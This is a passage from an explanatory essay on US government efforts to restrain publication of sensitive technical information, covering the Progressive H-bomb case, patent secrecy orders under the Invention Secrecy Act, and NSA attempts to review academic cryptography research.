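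The reasoning has some force, because a court can lift an injunction later but can't make people forget what they have read. This supports a short delay while someone checks the danger, although in 1971 Justice Brennan had rejected even a short delay unless the government proved that publication would inevitably and immediately cause a disaster.

The weakness in Warren's reasoning is that he compared how bad the outcomes were without saying how likely they were. He did not think the article was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because a country also needs large, sophisticated industry and many capable scientists. But he thought it *could possibly* help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and develop a bomb faster. If a small and unstated chance of catastrophe is enough to justify restraint, a judge could block a great deal of writing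 about physics or biology.

Warren's language became firmer between findings. He wrote in one that the article "could" speed up a weapons program and in a later one that it "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Stewart's 1971 test required that disclosure would *surely* cause such damage. Warren left out "surely" when he described the test, and he relied on the *likelihood* of injury in his legal conclusions. It is also hard to see how the harm was immediate, when any country that used the article would still have needed years of work.

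Warren answered that time itself can matter, citing Germany's failure to get its V-1 and V-2 weapons ready soon enough to change the outcome of the war. He also reasoned that the knowledge could not be as easy to obtain as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had hydrogen bombs more than a quarter of a century after the first American test.

But secrecy may have had little to do with why so few countries had hydrogen bombs. The writer William Sweet, whom the committee quotes, examined six major studies of nuclear proliferation published since 1974 and found that none had a chapter on hydrogen bombs. He suggested that experts may have thought the main damage was already done once a country had an atomic bomb. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is meant to control nuclear materials, which are harder to copy than an article.

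#### "Reason to believe"

The government relied on the Act's lesser offense, which requires only "reason to believe" that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Morland and Knoll believed the opposite, and Knoll told the court that publication would benefit the country by showing that its safety did not depend on secrecy.

Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the country or help a foreign one, mainly because some of the information was not public. He did not accuse them of lying. In effect, he considered what the facts gave them grounds to believe rather than what they actually believed, though he never put it this way. The magazine had argued that the government needed to show that someone would actually use the information to cause injury, which the government denied.

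On Warren's reading, officials may be able to supply the reason themselves by warning the writer. The department had warned the editors on March 1 and 2 that publication would help other countries. Warren recorded those warnings but did not say whether he relied on them. If a warning is enough, an honest writer who disagrees with the government would break the law by publishing after receiving one. Otherwise, the government would need to prove something about the writer's own knowledge, which is much harder.

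Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He was probably right about most articles on the bomb, but Morland and Knoll wanted to prove that official secrecy was hollow, and without the details readers would have had to take that on trust.

### Making a secret from public facts

The government argued that it could classify facts taken from public sources if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", they became dangerous enough. It also made a separate claim, which was easier to defend, that Morland's article contained a core of information nobody had published before. Jack Rosengren, a government weapons consultant, swore that no other publication went as far, and the government's lawyers said only a minor part of the secret material had appeared in public, in scattered places.

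The argument from compilation has some merit. A reader who finds twenty claims about a weapon, most of them wrong, may be no better off, so someone who picks out the right four and puts them in order has added something valuable. Warren stressed that Morland needed skill to ask the right questions and recognize what mattered, and compared him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

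But this reasoning makes ordinary scholarship suspect, since historians and scientists also select and combine public facts. A writer can't easily know when the combination has become secret, and the magazine argued that this made the Act unconstitutionally vague. It also argued that the Act was too broad, because it covered everything on the subject regardless of who had thought of it or how many people already knew it. Warren rejected both objections in one sentence.

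The magazine's best precedent was a federal appeals court's 1945 decision in a spy case. During the Second World War, a man named Heine had compiled reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry, using magazines, trade catalogs, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. The court held that the espionage law did not cover this work, because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found and sorted the same material. If a man working for an enemy in wartime could do this, a magazine surely had a strong claim to do it in peacetime. The government could answer that the Atomic Energy Act was a different law and covered "all data" on its subject.

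The government also said that it did not matter whether Morland had thought of some of the ideas himself, because Congress had made such information "classified at birth". In *'Born Classified'*, a *New York Law Journal* column, Goodale (1979) called the theory unique because the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked anything.

### The reports on the library shelf

In May 1979, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government weapons report on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government had declassified this report and a second one by mistake. The defendants said both had been available to the public for several years. The two sides agreed that the second report revealed what the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

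The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused on June 15, in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that a mistake by officials did not put the reports in the public domain, and that staff had removed them as soon as they discovered the mistake. He said he could only guess whether foreign scientists or spies had already read them.

Brennan wrote in 1971 that the government could not justify a prior restraint with conjecture. Warren nevertheless held the uncertainty against the publishers, saying they had not shown that the injunction had become useless. The heavy presumption against prior restraints should have required the government to show that the injunction was still useful.

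Warren relied on an appeals court decision that classified information becomes public only when the government officially discloses it. That case involved a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, whereas Morland had signed nothing. Warren also cited cases about whether the government must hand over documents, not whether a private person may publish what he knows. Even if the legal rule was right, a foreign weapons designer could still have copied the mistakenly declassified report in the library and used it.

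The defendants also produced newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles, which Warren found too vague and speculative. In March he had thought that two of the three key ideas in Morland's article might already be public, and he still believed that only Morland had described all three accurately and in detail.

### The appeal and the Hansen letter

The magazine appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago and asked for a quick hearing, which the court denied. It then asked the Supreme Court to order one. On July 2 the justices refused, with two dissenting, because the magazine had forfeited any right to a quick hearing by its delays in filing papers. The appeals court heard the case on September 13, six months after Warren's first order.

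Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, in which the winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. On August 27 he wrote to members of Congress and several newspapers, describing how he thought the weapon worked. He also complained that the government had taken no action against prominent scientists who, he believed, had revealed similar information.

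The department tried to warn everyone who had received the letter. When *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, seemed about to print it, the government obtained a restraining order from a San Francisco judge on September 15. *The Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper, was not on the government's list of recipients. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Madison paper learned of the order and published the letter the next day.

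On September 17 the Justice Department gave up both cases, saying that publication had made them pointless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1 in a one-word entry. The Progressive ran Morland's article on its November cover.

Accounts differ on how much Hansen revealed. The committee reported that his letter contained substantially the same Restricted Data as the article. Morland thought the letter was vague and had obvious errors, and says that everyone was surprised when the government treated it as a reason to drop the case. In June the government had dismissed other published accounts as speculation. It may have preferred to end the case before the appeals court, which had heard the arguments four days earlier, could rule against it. That is a guess, and the government's stated reason was that the secret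 was out.

Hansen's letter also exposed a weakness in the injunction. Warren's order applied to the defendants, their employees and their agents. Hansen was none of these, and had not seen Morland's design. The government had to win a new order for each new publisher, and could do so only if it knew who had the letter.

### What the lawsuit gave away

To win in court, the government had to set aside the department's rule against confirming published accounts of weapons design. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, swore that Morland had correctly described the basic principles of the weapon, and Rosengren swore that he had gone further than anyone else in identifying the American design. The government made both statements public, so readers learned that Morland's drawing, until then one amateur's theory among several, was broadly right.

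Kidder and other laboratory scientists told the committee that releasing the statements was a serious breach of security. The department answered that it had reviewed Rosengren's statement with the Justice Department and found it unclassified. This defense looks weak because the government's own lawyers had argued that readers give more weight to an official who knows the truth than to a reporter who is guessing. Brown was one of the most authoritative official sources in the country.

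The government could have sealed these two statements, as it did many others. Sealing them would have limited the damage but not prevented it, because the lawsuit itself showed publicly that officials took the article seriously. The committee asked why the government had not refused to comment, as it usually did. Officials never gave a full answer because they would not discuss the case while prosecutors were considering charges.

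The lawsuit also helped Morland correct his work. He gathered from the case that the errors in his description mattered, and began listing corrections. Someone anonymously sent him a newspaper clipping in an envelope from the Naval Research Laboratory. He learned more from the Los Alamos report, from Hansen's letter and, after the case ended, from censored versions of the secret court papers. The magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the article. Morland says some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong.

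In trying to stop Morland from publishing his article, the government created sealed files that were more dangerous and also had to be protected. When its lawyers asked the court to end the case, they said that some of their secret evidence was more sensitive than the article, according to a press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*.

Scientists who took part also faced risks. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist, wrote three statements for the court. In December 1979 the laboratory began investigating whether he had mishandled classified information, partly because of one of those statements. The department had reportedly declassified the information by the following month, but a laboratory security manager wrote that this did not change the original violation. A scientist who knew of DeWitt's case might well decide not to testify in a similar one, and the judge would then hear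 mainly from the government's experts.

The secret might have come out even if the government had not sued. Morland meant to publish anyway, Hansen was working separately, and the Los Alamos reports were on the shelf before the lawsuit. The injunction delayed the article by about six months, which may have had some value. But nobody has shown that the delay slowed a foreign weapons program, and the publicity gave other people a reason to look for the same information.

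### What the case settled

The case established very little as a matter of law. Warren's order was preliminary, the case never went to trial, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. The committee called its value as a precedent unclear. Parker (2009) takes a stronger view in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, writing that the opinion continues to provide precedent for future decisions about classification. Lawyers can cite the opinion, but because it comes from a single district court, judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

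The case shows that the government can win an order blocking publication, at least temporarily. Federal judges in Wisconsin and California each granted one, and both the appeals court and the Supreme Court declined to speed up the magazine's challenge. For someone with a timely article, a six-month delay may be nearly as bad as losing the case.

No appeals court has decided whether the Act makes a private person's own ideas secret from the moment they exist, or whether the Constitution would allow it. Warren did not discuss this "born secret" theory by name, but he could hardly have ruled as he did under the Act without accepting some of it. The courts also left open whether compiled public facts can be Restricted Data and whether "reason to believe" depends on what the publisher honestly thinks.

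Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told the committee in 1980 that the theory was constitutionally unacceptable. He thought the government must prove that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm, not just that the material belongs to a restricted category. He also thought the law could not work, because information cannot be made secret again once it is out. He supported an exception for public information, provided it depended on how widely the information was known rather than on whether an official had declassified it.

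The government's best answer is that some designs may be too dangerous to wait until harm is certain, and that Congress is better placed than a judge to decide which ones. That argument works only if the statute has clear limits, but the Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on nuclear weapons, including both working blueprints and good guesses.

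## Secrecy orders on private patent applications

The government learned of Morland's article from people who sent it in, and then had to persuade a judge to block publication. It has a more dependable system for inventions. Anyone who wants an American patent must describe the invention to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies read sensitive applications before the public does. An agency that objects can, without going to court, have the inventor barred from disclosing the invention.

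A patent application can reveal more than the product does. In 1950 testimony quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, a Navy patent lawyer said he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's ship paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story".

Congress first let officials keep inventions secret in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped that condition in 1940, and the 1951 Act replaced a series of temporary measures. The committee found that Congress had never explained why officials needed the power in peacetime. The question rarely came up for 27 years because the national emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept secrecy orders in force without review until March 1979.

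### From application to order

The Patent Office screens all applications. According to USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), its main guide was a list in which defense agencies described the technologies that concerned them. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out in *Invention Secrecy Hits Recent High* (2018) that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell how broadly the system applies.

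The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets a lower threshold for reviewing private patent applications than for keeping them secret. The commissioner of patents must show an application to the defense agencies if the commissioner thinks publishing it *might* harm national security. An agency can demand secrecy only if it believes publication *would* cause harm, but it does not have to prove this to anyone. If it makes the demand, the commissioner must issue the order.

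In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications and made 4,829 available to the agencies, which obtained 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 had arrived with classification markings, mostly from government bodies or their contractors, and the other 43 were unmarked. The agencies could therefore look at thousands of inventions to suppress a few dozen, although reviewers had to agree in writing to use what they read only to administer the Act.

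The agencies have about six months to decide whether to impose a secrecy order. During that time an inventor needs a license to apply for a patent abroad, but afterwards can generally apply without one. A screening backlog can use up much of this period. By January 1980, about 27,000 applications were waiting for security screening, a backlog of 64 working days. The Act does not stop inventors from publishing their work before an order arrives.

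There are three types of order. Type 1 covers technology under export controls and still allows most legitimate business use. Type 2 covers classified or classifiable information belonging to companies that have security agreements with the Defense Department. Type 3 is the strictest and forbids any further disclosure without the commissioner's consent. The USPTO explained in 1991 that Type 3 covers information that officials would classify for its content but cannot, because the government has no known property interest in it. The Act therefore lets the government restrict private work that it cannot classify, once someone applies for a patent on it.

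### Living under an order

A secrecy order covers the invention itself, not just the patent application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), inventors may not describe the invention in any form to people who did not already know about it, including their own employees, unless the order or a permit allows it. If they have already told an American about the invention, they must warn that person about the order. If they have told a foreigner, they must not mention the order to that person and must report them to the Patent Office. These reports help the government find out who else has the information.

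Willfully breaking a secrecy order can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses the patent and any claim against the government.

Each order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it as long as it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. In 1980 the NSA was still sponsoring orders on one application from 1933 and two from 1936. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the order on the patent application lasted until 1975. Any one of the armed services could request an order, but all three had to agree to lift it.

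An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the USPTO. According to the office's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), it forwards the petition to the appropriate defense agency to decide, so the agency that requested an order may also decide a petition against it. The inventor can then appeal to the secretary of commerce. Only three appeals reached the secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the secretary ruled. The USPTO now expects to receive about five petitions a year to cancel an order and 20 to loosen one.

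The inventor can also seek compensation once the office finds the invention patentable. Under the U.S. Code, if the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten of them. Large companies could receive large payments. International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, received $1 million for past claims over a radar invention, plus yearly license payments.

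An independent inventor has a harder time, because proving an invention's worth usually requires showing it to buyers, which the order forbids. David Pelton Moore applied to patent a rubber-based explosive in 1955, while the United Mine Workers were considering funding its production. Moore testified that the secrecy order ended the union's interest. The order lasted about a year, and he never learned which agency had asked for it.

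### How many orders there are

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the Patent Office's counts of secrecy orders. "John Doe" orders apply to private inventors, whose work the government neither owns nor paid for.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
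| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, and the Navy sponsored almost half of them. The NSA sponsored two, after none in the previous four years. Orders are still rare, since the patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The video *Your patent sucks* reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders for fiscal 2025.

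The zero for 2024 is odd because agencies that year obtained 102 Type 3 orders, which are designed for private inventions. Some may have gone to owners who had government funding but no security agreement with the Defense Department, but the published figures do not show why the counts differ.

An invention does not necessarily become public when its secrecy order ends. The Patent Office said it had no record of any invention released from a secrecy order in 2018 having since received a patent, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy 2018*.

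### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation tied to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order, requested by the NSA, that let him discuss the device's principles only with federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or way to appeal, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

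The order was also nearly impossible to obey. Davida learned of it by telephone, within earshot of students waiting to see him. His department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He had to name the people he had sent the report to, which meant involving his colleagues, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

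The university's chancellor complained to the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the research, and the national press reported the story. The Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told Congress that the agency had been trying to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed, and that a mid-level employee had been able to make the decision.

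The foundation's money may have made the NSA's request improper. The committee read the Act as allowing only the agency with a property interest in an invention to request an order on it. But nobody had settled whether the government's limited rights under a research grant count as a property interest.

Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors in Seattle had no such connection. They had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which they planned to sell, and applied for a patent on October 20, 1977. The NSA obtained a secrecy order at about the same time as Davida's, just as the six months ran out. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman said that his staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and that the Act forced the agency to make "a quick, snap decision".

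The Patent Office lifted the order that October, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the dispute had helped them market the device, because customers could conclude that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

Publicity seems to have helped these inventors more than the formal appeal process did. An inventor without a chancellor or a publicist might have waited much longer. The controversy also led to the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, which covered work that authors meant to publish rather than patent.

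### An order on work already presented abroad

The system made a similar mistake in January 1987 with three Israeli scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute. They had found a practical way for people to prove who they are without revealing anything an impostor could reuse. The method, which Landau describes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, belongs to a family called zero-knowledge proofs.

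In a simplified version, a smart card stores a secret number *s*, and a public register lists its square, *v* = *s*². All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*, a huge number whose prime factors nobody knows. The card picks a random number *r* and sends *x* = *r*². The card reader then randomly requests either *r* or *rs*, and checks that the square of the answer equals *x* or *xv*, respectively. A cheat can prepare for one request but not both, because anyone who had both answers could divide them to get *s*, and working out *s* from *v* is as hard as factoring *n*. A cheat fails each round about half the time, and has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 rounds.

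The three inventors applied for an American patent on July 9, 1986. At the Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on January 6, 1987, three days short of six months after the filing. By then the inventors had spent a summer lecturing on the work at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States. They had also presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and at a major cryptography conference.

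The order required them to warn every American they had told and to give the commissioner the names of the foreigners they had told. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, so Shamir wrote to its program committee about destroying the referees' copies.

Researchers alerted one another, scientists at Bell Labs made calls, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story. Landau believes that the NSA then got the order removed, though the agency would not acknowledge any role. The official reason for lifting it was that the inventors were not American citizens.

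A phrase in the application about "potential military applications" appears to have caused the order, because it obliged the Patent Office to send the application to all the defense agencies. The Army's reviewers apparently did not know that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. Under current rules, the USPTO does not show an application to defense agencies if the invention was made outside the United States. That rule would have prevented this order, but it also means that the agencies do not see foreign inventions this way.

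### The committee's criticisms and the agencies' reply

In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the secrecy order system was "heavily weighted against private inventors". To obtain an order, an agency needed only an opinion that disclosure would be harmful, and the Defense Department had delegated that judgment to low-ranking officials. The committee also objected that inventors had to petition before they could appeal. Congress had removed that requirement from the 1951 bill, but the Patent Office had restored it by regulation.

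The committee also accused officials of inconsistency. Officials insisted that a secrecy order still bound inventors who abandoned their applications, which implied that the idea was worth protecting. But when inventors asked for compensation, the defense agencies said an idea had no recognizable value until the Patent Office found it patentable.

No court had ever reviewed whether a particular order was appropriate, or tested the Act against the First Amendment. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007) reports that the John Doe orders had still not faced a successful constitutional challenge. Peter Rosenberg, a lawyer and patent examiner, had defended the Act by arguing that every patent applicant must accept government inspection, and that the government may take private property for public use if it pays. These are reasonable arguments for withholding a patent, but much weaker ones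 for forbidding the inventor to talk about the idea or publish it in a journal.

A secrecy order on a private inventor is also a prior restraint, but no judge has to approve it. The government does have one better argument than it had in the *Progressive* case, because the Invention Secrecy Act, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, explicitly punishes anyone who willfully publishes an invention under an order. Nobody can therefore argue that Congress failed to consider publication.

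The agencies mostly defended the law. Rene Tegtmeyer, the assistant commissioner for patents, said the petition stage gave inventors a prompt and economical decision from the people who knew most about the subject. Inman blamed the 1978 disputes on "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention to its application". The Justice Department's witness, H. Miles Foy, acknowledged that any flat ban on private speech raises a First Amendment issue, but would not say whether this one was constitutional. He noted that nobody had ever been prosecuted for breaking an order, so there was no court decision to go by.

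Inman was probably right that officials had been careless. But the Act makes carelessness easy because nobody outside the agency can refuse a bad request, and the Army's 1987 order suggests that more attention from the NSA was not enough to prevent careless requests. The committee wanted Congress to require a more demonstrable standard of harm, make agency heads request orders personally, and consider letting the commissioner refuse requests. Under the current U.S. Code, the commissioner must still issue an order based on the agency's opinion.

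### Work that inventors do not patent

The NSA saw Davida's device only because the foundation applied for a patent. Inman, the agency's director, said that if Davida had simply published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". An inventor can also keep the work a trade secret, as AI companies do with much of theirs. The Invention Secrecy Act does not require inventors to report their work, unlike the law on nuclear inventions.

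This is a serious limitation for code-breaking. Someone who invents a cipher device may want a patent to help sell it, but someone who finds a weakness in another person's cipher usually has no product to protect and can get credit by publishing. As with nuclear work, the risk of an order may also lead inventors to publish first or not to apply.

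## The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers

Through the patent system, the NSA saw only the ciphers that somebody wanted to patent. Academic cryptographers mostly wanted to publish, and no law clearly required them to show a paper to the government first. In 1981 a study group, most of whose members came from universities and scientific societies, proposed that cryptographers submit their papers to the NSA voluntarily. The NSA read dozens of papers this way and objected to very few, but it could not stop an author from publishing despite its objections.

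### The end of a near-monopoly

American officials at first had little reason to worry about outsiders' research on codes. The NSA had a near-monopoly on the subject from the early 1950s until about 1970, according to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of lectures that the agency kept secret at the time. Then banks and government departments began to worry about the security of their computers, and a few American companies saw a market for encryption.

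In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman showed how two people could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard their whole exchange.

The two people openly choose a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ after division by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes their key. If *p* is 17, *g* is 3 and the secrets are 4 and 6, they send each other 13 and 15 and both end up with 16. An eavesdropper could find secrets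 this small by trying every possibility, but in 1976 nobody outside government knew a practical way to find them when *p* has hundreds of digits.

Diffie and Hellman's method takes a few lines of algebra, so anyone who has read their paper can pass it on. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history, reports that after the paper was published, the agency accepted that the two men had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified.

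### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's work. He pointed out that federal arms export regulations covered encryption, and warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Hellman's group was due to present new results at an IEEE symposium that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

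Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay away from, and they would not tell him. As with nuclear secrets, a list of forbidden topics could have helped an adversary, but without one even a willing researcher can't cooperate.

John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, advised Hellman that he could legally publish. Neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent it. The government might argue that a public talk was an "export" under the Arms Export Control Act, but it was unclear whether a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman remembered Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

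Schwartz also recommended that Hellman speak in place of his graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, because they were not Stanford employees and the university might have trouble justifying their legal bills. At Cornell on October 10, the two students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action. Although Meyer had no authority to threaten anyone, his letter led Hellman to consult a lawyer and kept the students from giving their own talks.

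### The dispute over research grants

The NSA also tried to gain influence over the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic research. In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant, who also worked with the NSA, told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, held up new grants while the foundation's lawyers checked whether this was true. They found no such law, and the NSA's lawyers did not know of one either.

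The House Committee on Government Operations used the two agencies' letters and memos to trace what happened next. On April 20, 1977, Boak and another NSA official visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten replied that the foundation had checked this claim. The visitors dropped the subject, remarking only that they would have to get a law passed.

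Weingarten agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical review but would not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later the NSA thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the *security* implications of proposals as well. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it.

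These reviews gave the NSA an early view of new research, though the agency did not always understand it. It approved a proposal from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who later used the grant to develop RSA, a public-key system that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to the NSA's internal history, Rivest's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report.

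In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman, the NSA's director, called Adleman and said the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman did not want its money. He wondered whether the NSA would cut off his funds if he refused to let it classify his results.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, but with new conditions, which Wallerstein reproduces. Adleman had to notify the foundation immediately of any results that might need classification, let it review them before he published, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest's next grant, partly because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in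 September 1981.

The NSA had also offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). This would have let the NSA review every research proposal to see whether the work should be kept secret. The White House decided that the NSA and the NSF would both continue to fund the field, so a researcher who disliked the NSA's terms could still apply to the NSF.

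### Inman's case for restraint

Inman took over the NSA in the summer of 1977, and Meyer wrote his letter on Inman's first day. The following year Inman gave the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 he explained his concerns in a public speech. He thought academics might rediscover methods the NSA was using to read foreign messages. If they published these methods, foreign governments would improve their codes and the agency would lose the intelligence. He was also concerned that researchers might publish the principles behind America's own code machines and so help other countries attack them.

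Boak, writing for colleagues, thought the loss of foreign intelligence was the more likely of these harms. But a weakness in American equipment could have lasted a long time. Wallerstein notes that some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on codes it expected to use through 2030.

Inman did not want to stop private research, which he expected to benefit both business and government. He told *Science* that he would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gave officials over nuclear information. In his 1979 speech he set conditions for any restriction on publishing cryptography in the United States:

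- It should cover only a "central core" of critical information whose release would be likely to do discernible harm.
- The rules should be as clear as possible without giving away secrets.
- The government should have to prove its case and get a judge's approval, perhaps from a special court with its own security precautions.
- Anyone who lost money because of a restriction should receive full and prompt compensation.

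These conditions would have protected researchers much better than the Invention Secrecy Act protects inventors. They would also have set up a permanent system of prior restraint for part of an academic field.

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or try voluntary compliance. He sought a law first. According to the agency's history, his bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect individual rights and academic freedom. Boak admitted that the NSA had made only "half-hearted" attempts to compare cryptology with nuclear weapons, and that the public did not see cryptology as comparably dangerous.

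In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the arms export regulations were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. But it thought a legal requirement to submit papers for review might meet First Amendment standards if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Hellman saw a practical problem with any such law, because researchers could give "100 talks" about their work before they submitted a paper.

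Inman debated the question with Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codes, before a House subcommittee in March 1980. Kahn thought policing ideas was impossible and would do the country more harm than good. Inman agreed that it would be "extraordinarily difficult" and did not think any system would work unless the researchers accepted it. He also said the government had already examined every idea the academics had produced, usually years earlier. He was more worried about what they might discover in the next decade.

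Nobody outside the government could check this claim. It also slightly weakens Inman's case, because a country that had secretly discovered the same ideas would learn nothing from the academics. But many countries were much less skilled at cryptography than the United States, and the NSA would not have wanted them to catch up.

Hellman thought that secrecy was protecting less and less. Kahn, an outsider, had estimated that the NSA could break only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted, and Hellman believed the share was falling. Separately, Hellman pointed out that the United States was the most computerized country in the world and so had the most to lose if banks and companies used weak codes.

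### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, brought the two sides together. The Public Cryptography Study Group, funded by the NSF, first met on March 31, 1980. Its nine members were:

- Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel;
- George Davida, representing the IEEE's Computer Society;
- Werner Baum, the chairman, who had been chancellor of Davida's university when Davida received his secrecy order;
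- Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor who was about to become chancellor at Berkeley;
- Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors;
- one representative each from the IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics.

Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped edit the journal *Cryptologia*, attended the second meeting as an observer. He wrote to Heyman that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some were or had been NSA consultants.

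Daniel Schwartz asked the members to accept for the time being that private cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. They could not check this claim, because the evidence was secret and they neither sought nor received security clearances. On May 29, 1980, they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without committing themselves to recommend one.

The House Committee on Government Operations had reservations about this. It complained that the members had not received the Justice Department's 1978 opinion, although others in the debate had known of it for two years. It also retold a story from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government showed a judge a decoded North Vietnamese naval order as its "worst" example of the harm that publication would do. The director of the NSA had sent the decoded text in nested sealed envelopes, carried by a courier with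 a briefcase shackled to his wrist. A *Washington Post* reporter recognized the text and found it in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had published in 1968.

The story shows why outsiders might want more than an official's word before they agree to censorship, though it doesn't show that Inman was wrong about cryptography.

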